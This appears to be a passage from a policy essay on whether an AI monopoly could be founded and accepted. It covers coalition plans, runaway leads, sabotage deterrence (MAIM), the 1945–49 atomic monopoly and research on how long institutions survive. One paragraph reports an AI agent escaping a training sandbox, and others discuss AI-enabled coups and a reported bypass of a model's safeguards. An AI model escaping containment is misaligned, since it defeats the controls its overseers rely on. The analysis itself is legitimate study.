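China would have much more to give up. Under Forethought's plan, it could buy at most 23% of the equity, and only if no other later member or company bought any. It would get about 1% more for good standing. In the earlier example of two rivals, the weaker one had a 40% chance of winning the race and would have refused any deal worth less than 25 units. If the coalition denied it chips and its chance fell to 20%, racing would be worth only 5 units, and even a small share would look attractive. Because the chip restrictions would make joining sensible, China's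 signature would be weak evidence that it accepted the monopoly.

An excluded state could also try to restrain the coalition with threats. A state that built AGI alone would have to worry that others would cut off its chips. Forethought points out that a coalition could include the whole supply chain and would face fewer potential enemies, so threats against it would be weaker. But excluded states could make more extreme threats if they feared being shut out for good. China might also put pressure on Taiwan, which could hurt the project's chip supply more than any attack on its laboratories.

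Stealing the model weights would take fewer resources than racing or going to war, and the larger training runs Forethought describes would make the weights more valuable. The coalition would be protecting them in several countries at once, and a country it had cut off from trade would have little reason not to steal them.

China might instead build a rival project with other excluded states. It would progress more slowly without the best chips, but it could offer its partners the votes and influence the nine founders refused them. Forethought lists racing and conflict among the risks of leaving China out. If the rival project succeeded, the monopoly would end, and two groups of governments would be racing each other, with far more money than the companies they replaced.

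## A monopoly imposed after a decisive lead

Few people openly recommend that one actor impose an AI monopoly, but many worry about it. In the usual account, AI speeds up AI research, the gap between the leader and its rivals widens, the leader cuts off the rivals' chips or disables their projects, and the rivals give in. Each step could fail separately.

### How a lead could grow

AI can speed up AI research only if it can do most of what researchers do, and only if extra research keeps producing better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this speedup could be so strong that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats as typical of people who expect one winner. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more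 resources than catching up with it, especially for a follower that can learn from the leader's own models. It acknowledges, however, that AI might keep finding better algorithms, which would let the leader extend its lead for a time.

Faster research widens the gap only if the leader can keep the results to itself. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, roughly estimates this effect. Software now improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, which quadruples what a given amount of computing power can do. If automation made this four times faster, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for the overall quality of the technology and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of that half, which leaves about 0.5 a year. If rivals failed to copy only a tenth, 0.2 would remain. Sytsma offers some evidence for the half but none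 for the quarter.

A lead could also become permanent without an intelligence explosion. A company with better AI gets more customers, learns from how they use it, and spends the profits on more chips. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, leads in technology and in deployment would each fade at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, but each adds to the other at a rate of 0.9. Two leads of equal size would therefore both grow, although a shortage of hardware would slow them. If the feedback rate were 0.1, both would shrink. No historical data exist for these feedbacks, so the model can show how lasting dominance could arise but not how likely it is. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and does what its owners want.

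Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do all the work, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger, because output can pay for more AI workers, who produce more output. Suppose one bloc has 60% of the world's output and grows at 6% a year, while the other has 40% and grows at 4%, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The larger bloc would have about 86% of the world's output after 15 years and 93% after 16.

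This works only for a country or trading bloc that starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Forethought's main doubt is about diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers. Companies in the leading country would want to sell AI services abroad, and their AIs might, for example, teach German workers to build robots in German factories. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many of these sales, making its own citizens poorer for a while. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) predicts that AI will spread quickly anyway, mainly because more efficient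 methods let followers do more with less computing power.

One reader replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they couldn't keep up with a country making progress a hundred times faster than normal. This is a good answer where people have to learn and rebuild each technology, but a weaker one for stolen model weights, because the thief gets the whole system at once. A follower with slightly worse AI could also automate some of its copying.

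### Stopping the rivals

Cutting off chips may slow a rival without stopping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower catching up with a leader that has paused. Each month the follower closes the gap by a fixed amount, a, through its own research, and by a fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains through copying. If the gap starts at G, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

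In a version where the follower's research capacity also grows, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth in research capacity adds 1.3. A few months could be very valuable to a leader that wants to pause for safety work, but they are not enough for a monopoly, which needs rivals to stay behind permanently.

The leader would therefore have to keep racing ahead or disable the rival projects, by corrupting their training runs, attacking their data centres or threatening war. This assumes that its AI can defeat whatever the rivals have by then. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a system that would be decisive against today's AI might not be decisive against AI only slightly behind it. Military strength may also depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build. And if nuclear deterrents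 survive, as Fearon expects, a rival with nuclear weapons could refuse to give in even if its AI projects were behind or disabled.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a state that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and that this may sometimes prove unworkable.

Rivals will comply only if they believe both the leader's threats and its promise to leave them alone once they obey. But a lead large enough to make the threats believable makes the promise hard to believe. Some states might hide their projects instead of closing them.

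### Why rule by force has usually needed cooperation

Rulers can fall quickly when their soldiers stop obeying. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, mutinied after being told to fire on demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect reparations, and miners and railway workers refused to work for them. The occupiers had to bring in their own railwaymen, and the refusal made the occupation expensive but did not defeat it. The German government paid the strikers by printing money, which helped ruin its currency, and ended the resistance after about eight months.

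Policing a hostile population takes many people. James Quinlivan of RAND found in 1995 that serious unrest in places such as Malaya and Northern Ireland had required about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, controlling 8 billion people would take 160 million soldiers and police. The world's armed forces together have fewer than 30 million active members.

An AI monopoly might need far fewer people, because it could leave other countries' courts, schools and taxes alone and police only their data centres. It would still depend on local officials to report chip purchases. Policing would also get harder as AI became cheaper to build. Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who proposed MAGIC in 2023, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink within a few years until monitoring became impossible. The monopoly would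 then have to watch ordinary offices and homes, and the number of people it needed would rise towards Quinlivan's figures.

### Whether automation makes acceptance unnecessary

The miners in the Ruhr had power because the occupiers needed coal and couldn't dig it themselves. If machines could have dug the coal, run the trains and guarded the mines, the miners would have had nothing to withhold. Soldiers who refuse to shoot and taxpayers who refuse to pay would lose their power in the same way. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and "enforce total control internally". Forethought suggests that a small group could stage a coup and use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy.

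Oil provides a partial test of this argument, because it lets a government fund itself without taxing many people. Several monarchies around the Persian Gulf have used oil money to survive for decades without competitive national elections. The shah of Iran could also rely on oil money instead of taxpayers, but he still depended on the workers who produced the oil. When they went on strike in the autumn of 1978, they cut off most of his income, and he left the country the following January.

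A ruler who wants an automated state must first build one with human help. Engineers have to train the models, officers have to hand over command, and foreign suppliers have to deliver chips and machine parts. Forethought expects most new physical technology, including robots, to come from outside the United States even if the United States leads in AI, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. The leader would therefore still depend on other countries for some years. Secrecy could weaken this check, since people can't refuse to help with a plan they don't know about.

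Automation also replaces the need for loyal soldiers with a need for reliable AI. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A government would be reckless to give an army to systems that behave like this, so a monopoly has reason to keep relying on human soldiers. But safety work that makes AI more obedient would make a monopoly less dependent on people as well as less likely to lose control of its AI.

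A ruler who no longer needed the public could still be overthrown by colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed 205 of them. Automation might shrink the group of insiders to the few people who can give the AI orders. They would be easier to watch than a whole army, but any one of them could do more damage. If the AI obeyed only one person, that person could be safe from colleagues until old age or illness raised the question of succession.

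The argument that acceptance is unnecessary seems right for a state with reliable AI, a fully automated economy and no armed rival. It applies much less to the years before that, when people who could refuse still matter. Their ability to refuse is one more reason to settle binding terms early.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not use that monopoly to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

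Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic plants before they became dangerous. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should demand a Soviet withdrawal from Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if Moscow refused.

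President Truman rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds. In August 1950 his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the idea, and a week later Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" in a broadcast. The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, but his government had also rejected preventive war throughout the American nuclear monopoly.

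The practical obstacles were just as large. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the air force's plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American planners also had little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were.

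The American atomic monopoly did not even make the Soviet Union comply on smaller matters. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain, though none of them could carry atomic bombs. Stalin had felt able to start the blockade when only the United States had the bomb, and he lifted it in May 1949 after the airlift had succeeded.

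American officials were also wrong about how long the lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Spies had helped them, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. The first Soviet device closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Leaders who think they have years to decide about a rival's AI project could make the same mistake.

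This is one case, and an AI lead could differ in important ways. Atomic bombs did not help to design better atomic bombs, so the American lead didn't grow by itself, as an AI lead would in an intelligence explosion. AI might also disable rival projects without killing anyone, which would remove much of Truman's moral objection and the burden of fighting a war. The case is better evidence about governments that doubt they can win without heavy losses than about one that is sure it can.

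### How rivals might act first

Rivals who believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage have a reason to race, and also a reason to attack the leader before it wins.

Suppose a state would lose 40 units if a rival achieved dominance, and sabotage would stop the rival half the time. A covert cyberattack with an expected loss of 4 units is worth trying once the state thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of success. An airstrike on data centres, with an expected loss of 15 units because of the risk of war, is worth it only above 75%. A worried government would probably start with covert attacks, possibly long before anyone was sure that the rival was close.

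*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to turn this danger into a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of AI should expect others to sabotage it, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, by physical attacks on data centres. That prospect should deter states from trying. The three think the threat already exists because AI projects are so easy to sabotage, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

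Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation responds to a visible attack, whereas under MAIM, governments would have to act on guesses about research inside another country's laboratories. An intelligence explosion might need no new data centre and show few outward signs. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, has argued that the proposal needs clearer and earlier red lines. A state could also disperse and harden its computers so that only a large attack would work, and attacking a nuclear power on its own soil may be too dangerous for the threat to be credible.

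Defenders of MAIM can reply that spies don't need to see everything. A leader that suspects others have access to its systems has to slow down and check its own code, and so loses part of its lead. This argument seems plausible for cyberattacks but doubtful for airstrikes. If MAIM worked, it could also stop a coalition like Forethought's, because an excluded China would have little reason to see nine allied governments as less threatening than one.

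The uncertain period before AGI may be the most dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), blames most of the danger on how long that period lasts, because governments may misjudge one another while nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She suggests that faster development could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in accidents or violent conflict. Kreps may be right that uncertainty causes miscalculation, but a faster race would also leave less time to negotiate the assurances that could make an attack unnecessary.

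CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. The report is public, so Chinese officials can read these recommendations. Miotti's proposal in Persuasion would have many states agree not to build superintelligence and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone outside the group who tried. That would impose a ban on outsiders without giving any member a monopoly.

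### The American suspension of June 2026

The United States has already shown that it can quickly cut foreigners off from a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available to fewer customers. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

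Anthropic had to comply at once, so it turned the models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government appeared to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and said other public models could find the same software weaknesses. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

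The US government first eased the restrictions for selected American companies and agencies, then lifted them on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

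The order came from a security concern, not an attempt to create a monopoly. It lasted 18 days and did not stop anyone from building a rival model. Critics cited in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) said it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. The order hurt the United States because foreign customers could turn to competing suppliers. Under an AI monopoly, they would have no other supplier. An American official could send a letter that cut off a hospital in France from the only available system, with no vote and perhaps no explanation.

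### OpenAI's statement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. As Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

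Other developers are moving in a similar direction. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI and said his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If the leading labs do slow down together, none of them is likely to gain a decisive lead. But both companies made these promises while they had strong competitors, and the promises would not bind a government that took over a leading lab.

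NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it wants a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner. Competition matters because keeping humans in control of AI would not by itself prevent an imposed monopoly. One government could have perfect control over its AI and use it to rule everyone else. A promise to keep humanity in control rules that out only if "humanity" means more people than those who run the data centres.

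## How much founding affects acceptance and survival in past institutions

Researchers have also compared hundreds of international organisations and constitutions, and smaller numbers of imposed governments and peace settlements, to find out which ones last, because single cases such as the Baruch Plan or the Western alliance cannot show what usually happens. Their results support consent less clearly than Ikenberry's theory might suggest. Founding membership has at most an uncertain effect on how long an international organisation survives, and peace after civil wars has lasted longer when one side won than when the sides negotiated.

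### What makes people accept an international body

In 2019 the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published a survey experiment from four countries in different parts of the world. Respondents read short descriptions of organisations that deal with the economy, security or the climate. The descriptions varied at random in how the organisation made decisions and what it achieved, so differences in respondents' confidence could be traced to what they had read. Both procedure and performance affected confidence, and neither clearly mattered more. Confidence in economic organisations depended on more of their qualities than confidence in climate organisations did.

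Results matter more when people have a personal stake in them. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, also in 2019, ran many experiments on whether people accept decisions by public authorities. Getting the outcome they wanted affected people's acceptance much more than the fairness of the procedure did. A company that must close its frontier laboratory has a great deal at stake, so compensation would probably do more than a fair vote to reconcile it to an AI monopoly. Citizens of a country that never had such a laboratory are more like the respondents in the 2019 survey, and they may care about both the procedure and the outcome.

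People also judge distant institutions by the ones they know. Dellmuth and Tallberg found in 2015 that people who trusted their own country's institutions tended to trust the United Nations too. In 2022 they and their colleagues compared the public with politicians, officials and other leading figures in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The leading figures generally had more confidence in six global organisations, and trust in domestic institutions helped explain the gap. An AI monopoly might therefore start with little public confidence where people distrust their own government, even if it was founded fairly.

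There is less evidence on how the distribution of votes affects acceptance. In the late 2000s the World Values Survey asked people in many countries which of France, China and India had no permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and many could not say. Voting shares can hardly affect the opinions of people who don't know about them, but people may still react to the countries they believe are in charge. Tana Johnson found in 2011 that people's views of an international organisation depended partly on which states they thought controlled it. Many people would therefore have an opinion about an "American" AI monopoly, even if few might notice a clause giving the United States 52% of the votes.

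All this research measures opinions, and the experiments measure them minutes after people read a description. It doesn't show whether governments would obey an unpopular decision. The experiments vary how an organisation works, so they leave open whether people would still resent a well-run body that came to power by force.

### How many international organisations have died

Governments founded 561 international organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) no longer existed in 2015. This count covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent office and regular meetings, and those inactive for ten years are counted as dead. The 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within 20 years.

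Governments dissolved 58 of these organisations and let another 48 lapse, but in 101 cases another body replaced or absorbed the organisation. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that legal arrangements or assets passed to a successor in 21 of 26 major organisations that had ended. The UN's refugee agency, for example, took over much of the work of the International Refugee Organization. This continuity is useful when the work is helping refugees, but it carries a risk for an AI monopoly, because a successor could inherit the chips and model weights without the promises that had persuaded states to join.

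Organisations with worldwide membership have died less often than regional ones (28% against 41%), and those open to any state have outlasted those that restrict membership. Most of the open organisations are also worldwide, so the two effects are hard to separate. It is therefore unclear how far these patterns favour a monopoly founded by many countries over one founded by a narrow coalition. Size is also a doubtful predictor, because successful organisations attract more members, so one with 150 members today may have started with 20.

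The First World War allows a cleaner comparison because it affected every organisation at about the same time. Of the 47 that existed when it began, 16 had died by 1929. Organisations with restricted membership died about three times as often as open ones, and European ones more than four times as often as worldwide ones. With so few cases, these ratios are very rough.

An institution's purpose also affects its survival. Technical bodies such as the Universal Postal Union have lasted well, while security organisations have been the most likely to end without a successor. An AI monopoly would do technical work, but governments would care about it for much the same reasons they care about armies, so the postal union's long life is weak evidence that an AI monopoly would last.

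According to *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, outside shocks are a leading reason that international organisations end. Some survive a shock only by changing their terms. In 1856 the European powers set up a commission, with its own vessels, police and courts, to keep the lower Danube open to shipping. It and the older Rhine commission both survived the First World War, but the new balance of power changed their membership. Russia, Germany, Austria and Turkey lost their seats on the Danube commission, while the Rhine commission readmitted France and moved its headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg.

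### Which features predict survival

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied why organisations die. They analysed 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, chosen to represent different regions and policy fields, with a few prominent ones such as the UN and NATO added. By 2014, 36 had died outright, 16 had been replaced and nine had merged with another. They used survival analysis, which estimates how much a feature such as majority voting raises or lowers an organisation's risk of dying in a given year, compared with other organisations of the same age.

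In one study of international organisations, the size of the permanent staff mattered most for survival. In its models, organisations with more than 50 staff had a yearly risk of death roughly 77 to 90% lower than smaller ones. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic council. Staff can broker compromises, find new tasks and look for money. For example, when the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other governments.

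Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that staff size may partly reflect how much governments already valued an organisation. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Even so, a serious AI laboratory would have far more than 50 employees, and organisations that large rarely die. But employees who want to keep their jobs have a reason to save the organisation whether or not it keeps its founding terms.

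Three results bear directly on how founders design an organisation:

- Members and their power: neither the number of members nor the distribution of power among them significantly affected the risk of death. Nor did it matter how democratic the members were.
- Exit and amendment: clauses that let members leave or change the treaty made no significant difference, although founders often negotiate them carefully to help an organisation cope with surprises.
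- Majority voting: organisations that could decide by majority were more likely to die in their first ten years or so than those that needed consensus, and less likely afterwards.

The findings on power and democracy count somewhat against Ikenberry's theory that a large power gap and democratic members help create lasting institutions. But his theory is about orders built after major wars, and this sample also includes bodies such as a Latin American organisation for plant and animal health, so it tests the theory only loosely.

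The estimated effect of majority voting depends on an organisation's age. In one model, it multiplied the yearly risk of death by about six in the fifth year but cut that risk by more than half by the twentieth. These estimates are imprecise, because only 12 of the 60 organisations with majority voting died. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable groups of allies may form after the early years, making it easier to assemble a majority and avoid deadlock. Another possibility is that organisations whose members resent being outvoted break up early, leaving the more contented ones.

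Debre and Dijkstra put every kind of majority voting in one category, so an organisation where each country has one vote counts the same as one where rich countries have more. Their study therefore cannot show whether giving most of the votes to the largest contributor makes an organisation last longer.

In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) identified 21 major organisations that had died since 1815, although major organisations died at a much lower rate than minor ones. One member's departure is rarely enough to kill an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally cause death, and in an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they found that the risk rises with the share of members that leave. Organisations tended to survive even when the strongest country in their region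 left, and many of those countries later returned, often after reforms.

That is encouraging for organisations the United States has left since 2025, but less so for an AI monopoly whose American host could leave and keep the chips.

### Organisations that survive without working

In studies like these, the organisations that Gray calls zombies count as survivors. She looked at 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, and classed one as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than a gravity model of trade predicted. This test is rough, since members may trade little because of a war that no secretariat could have stopped, or trade a lot for reasons unrelated to the organisation.

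Gray explains the difference between working organisations and zombies mainly by the quality and independence of their staff, which can depend on a choice made at the founding. The Caribbean Community put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the Guyanese prime minister's role in creating it. Guyana was then fairly prosperous by regional standards, and the founders had no reason to expect its decline. It later became one of the poorest countries in the Western Hemisphere, crime rose in the capital, and the organisation struggled to recruit senior staff.

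An AI monopoly would recruit staff more easily, because it would offer the only jobs at the frontier. Staff independence would be harder to get right. Gray's theory suggests that members should let the staff carry out policy without constant interference, but that freedom could also help the staff escape the founding members' control.

Outsiders could also miss signs of decline. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary lull from lasting decline. The method works best for bodies whose work is public. A secret AI project could hold every scheduled meeting while a few officials made the important decisions elsewhere.

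### Constitutions and governments imposed from outside

International organisations almost always begin with a treaty, so they provide little evidence about imposed foundings. National constitutions provide more. In a 2009 book, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined nearly every national constitution since 1789 and estimated their average life expectancy at 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend, were more detailed, and involved more groups in making and defending them. The finding about involving more groups is some of the best statistical evidence that a broad founding makes an institution more durable.

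But a country's constitution counts as surviving until another replaces it, even if the government ignores it. The finding on amendment also differs from Debre and Dijkstra's result for international organisations. This may be because a national government can use an amendment procedure by itself, whereas changing a treaty usually requires many governments to agree.

In a 2008 article, the same three scholars looked at constitutions written under foreign occupation. These have usually been short-lived, though Japan's took effect in 1947 and went without amendment for more than 75 years. But occupied countries have often just lost a war, and many would probably have gone through several constitutions even without an occupation.

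An imposed constitution can also outlive the terms that mattered most to those who imposed it. The United States occupied Cuba after the war of 1898 and agreed to leave only if the 1901 constitution included a clause letting it intervene in Cuban affairs. It gave up that right in 1934, about a generation later, but its forces still hold the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which it obtained under the same clause.

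Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013) studied 70 cases in the twentieth century in which a foreign power replaced another country's government, and found that these interventions generally did not make countries more democratic. Holding elections and building new institutions helped only in societies that were already wealthy, fairly homogeneous and experienced with representative government. West Germany and Japan met those conditions far better than Iraq or Afghanistan did.

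A 2021 book by Downes covers about 120 leaders removed by foreign powers since 1816. Countries were more likely to fall into civil war after these interventions, and the leaders that outsiders installed were more likely to lose power by violent or irregular means. Downes argues that an installed leader has to please both the foreign patron and the local population, and that serving one often angers the other. An AI monopolist that relied on friendly governments to police data centres in their countries would put those governments in the same position. It would depend on them less if it could inspect every data centre remotely.

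These studies can also overstate the harm intervention does, because foreign powers often intervene in countries that are already unstable. Downes uses statistical comparisons with similar countries to reduce the problem, but no comparison can account for everything an invader knew when it chose its target.

### Why peace lasts longer after victory

The strongest evidence in favour of imposition comes from civil wars. Monica Toft (2010) found that, among civil wars that ended between 1940 and 2002, those that ended in a negotiated settlement were about twice as likely to start again as those that one side won. Peace was most stable after rebel victories. Roy Licklider (1995) found a similar advantage for victory, but only in wars over ethnic or religious identity. He also found that mass killing was more likely after victories in such wars.

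Disputes between states show a similar pattern. Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush (2003) compared settlements of military disputes since 1816 and found that peace lasted longer after one side imposed terms than after both sides negotiated them. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter (2008) studied wars between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when the winner changed the loser's government. These findings suggest that consent is not the only reliable basis for a lasting order.

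The usual explanation is that victory removes the loser's ability to fight. A negotiated settlement leaves two armed organisations in place, and each may return to war if it thinks it has been cheated. Barbara Walter argues that the most dangerous moment is when fighters must disarm, because whoever disarms first is exposed. The same commitment problem divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

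Toft adds that rebels usually need popular support to win and need to keep it to govern. If she is right, part of the stability after rebel victories comes from acceptance. A government that defeated its rivals with automated weapons would have needed much less popular support to win, so it would not be very comparable to the rebels in her sample.

Negotiated settlements are more likely to last when someone enforces them or when they divide power widely. Virginia Page Fortna (2008) found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) studied 38 negotiated settlements from 1945 to 1998 and found that peace was more likely to last when the sides shared power in more areas, such as the army, the economy and territory. The founders of an AI monopoly could share power in the same way by dividing control of chips as well as votes.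 Finding peacekeepers would be harder, because there may be no outside force strong enough to restrain the monopoly.

These studies define success as the absence of renewed war, so they don't distinguish between populations that are peaceful because they are content, exhausted or terrified. They also measure outcomes only from the end of the war, which leaves out the deaths needed to reach victory. An AI monopolist that won without a battle would avoid those deaths, but the studies provide little evidence about such victories.

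### How selection distorts the comparison

Founders tend to use consent where interests already overlap and force where they don't, which can make consent look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 foundings are easy and 100 are hard, and that 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones survive, whether founders use consent or force. If founders use consent for 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, and force for the rest, 70 of the 100 consensual foundings will survive but only 40 of the 100 forced ones. A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that consent works much better, although in this example it makes no difference.

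In civil wars, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The two sides tend to negotiate when neither can win, and two evenly matched armies remain a danger whatever the terms of the treaty. Victory is more common when one side is much stronger, and the weaker side would have had trouble fighting again however the war ended. Some of the advantage Toft found for victory may therefore come from the balance of power before the war ended.

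Most failed attempts never enter the records, which adds another bias. Governments drafted a charter for an International Trade Organization in 1948, but the United States did not ratify it and the body never opened. A list of international organisations leaves it out, along with the Atomic Development Authority that Baruch proposed. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this bias could matter.

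| | By consent | By force |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Institutions that open | 50 | 80 |
| Still working after 20 years | 35 | 40 |
| Success rate if researchers see only those that opened | 70% | 50% |
| Success rate among all attempts | 35% | 40% |

Here consent does better in the records, but force succeeds slightly more often once the failures are included. Different numbers would give a different answer, and many datasets also omit failed conquests. A rival power deciding whether to negotiate an AI monopoly for ten years needs the figures in the bottom row, which nobody has counted.

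Statistical controls help when researchers can measure what made a case easy or hard, such as a country's income or the length of a war. But researchers can't easily measure how much two governments trusted each other before signing an agreement, and that trust may explain both why they signed and why the agreement lasted.

### Applying the counts to an AI monopoly

No dataset compares founding by consent, by a narrow coalition and by imposition for the same kind of institution. Records of international organisations cover agreements among governments, while records of victories cover states and armies. The 39% death rate of organisations and the failure rate of imposed governments therefore describe bodies that do different jobs, and the two rates use different definitions of failure.

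An AI monopoly would also differ from nearly all of the past cases, in some ways that favour its survival and others that threaten it. Major wars have ended many organisations, and a monopoly with a decisive lead might prevent the wars that would otherwise end it. On the other hand, most past organisations could survive because little depended on them. Several governments might risk a great deal to control superintelligence, whereas hardly anyone would go to war to control the international postal system.

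Organisations fail most often in their first decades, and constitutions last about 19 years on average, but these figures are harder to apply to an AI monopoly if an intelligence explosion speeds up change. If the risks come from the time people need to build trust, the monopoly would face a long dangerous period. If they come from changes in technology and power, decades of such changes could happen in a few years, and a treaty might be out of date before its inspectors were in place.

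The counts are therefore reason to doubt that consent always lasts or that force always fails, but they are a poor basis for estimating an AI monopoly's chance of surviving 20 years. The mechanisms behind past outcomes are more useful than the averages for thinking about AI. If victory brings peace by removing the loser's ability to fight, a treaty that actually closed rival laboratories and put their chips under joint control could have a similar effect without a war. A conqueror that failed to find a hidden laboratory would not get that benefit.

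## Votes weighted by economic size at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. Since the 1940s, it has used weighted voting, in which members with larger economies put in more money and have more votes. Debre and Dijkstra did not examine weighted voting separately from other kinds of majority rule. Forethought's proposed AI project would also tie votes to money, so it could face disputes like the IMF's over voting power.

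### How the IMF sets votes

Each member has a quota, which is the amount of money it must make available to the IMF. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, each worth about $1.34 at the end of 2023. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota. It also gets the same number of "basic votes" as every other member.

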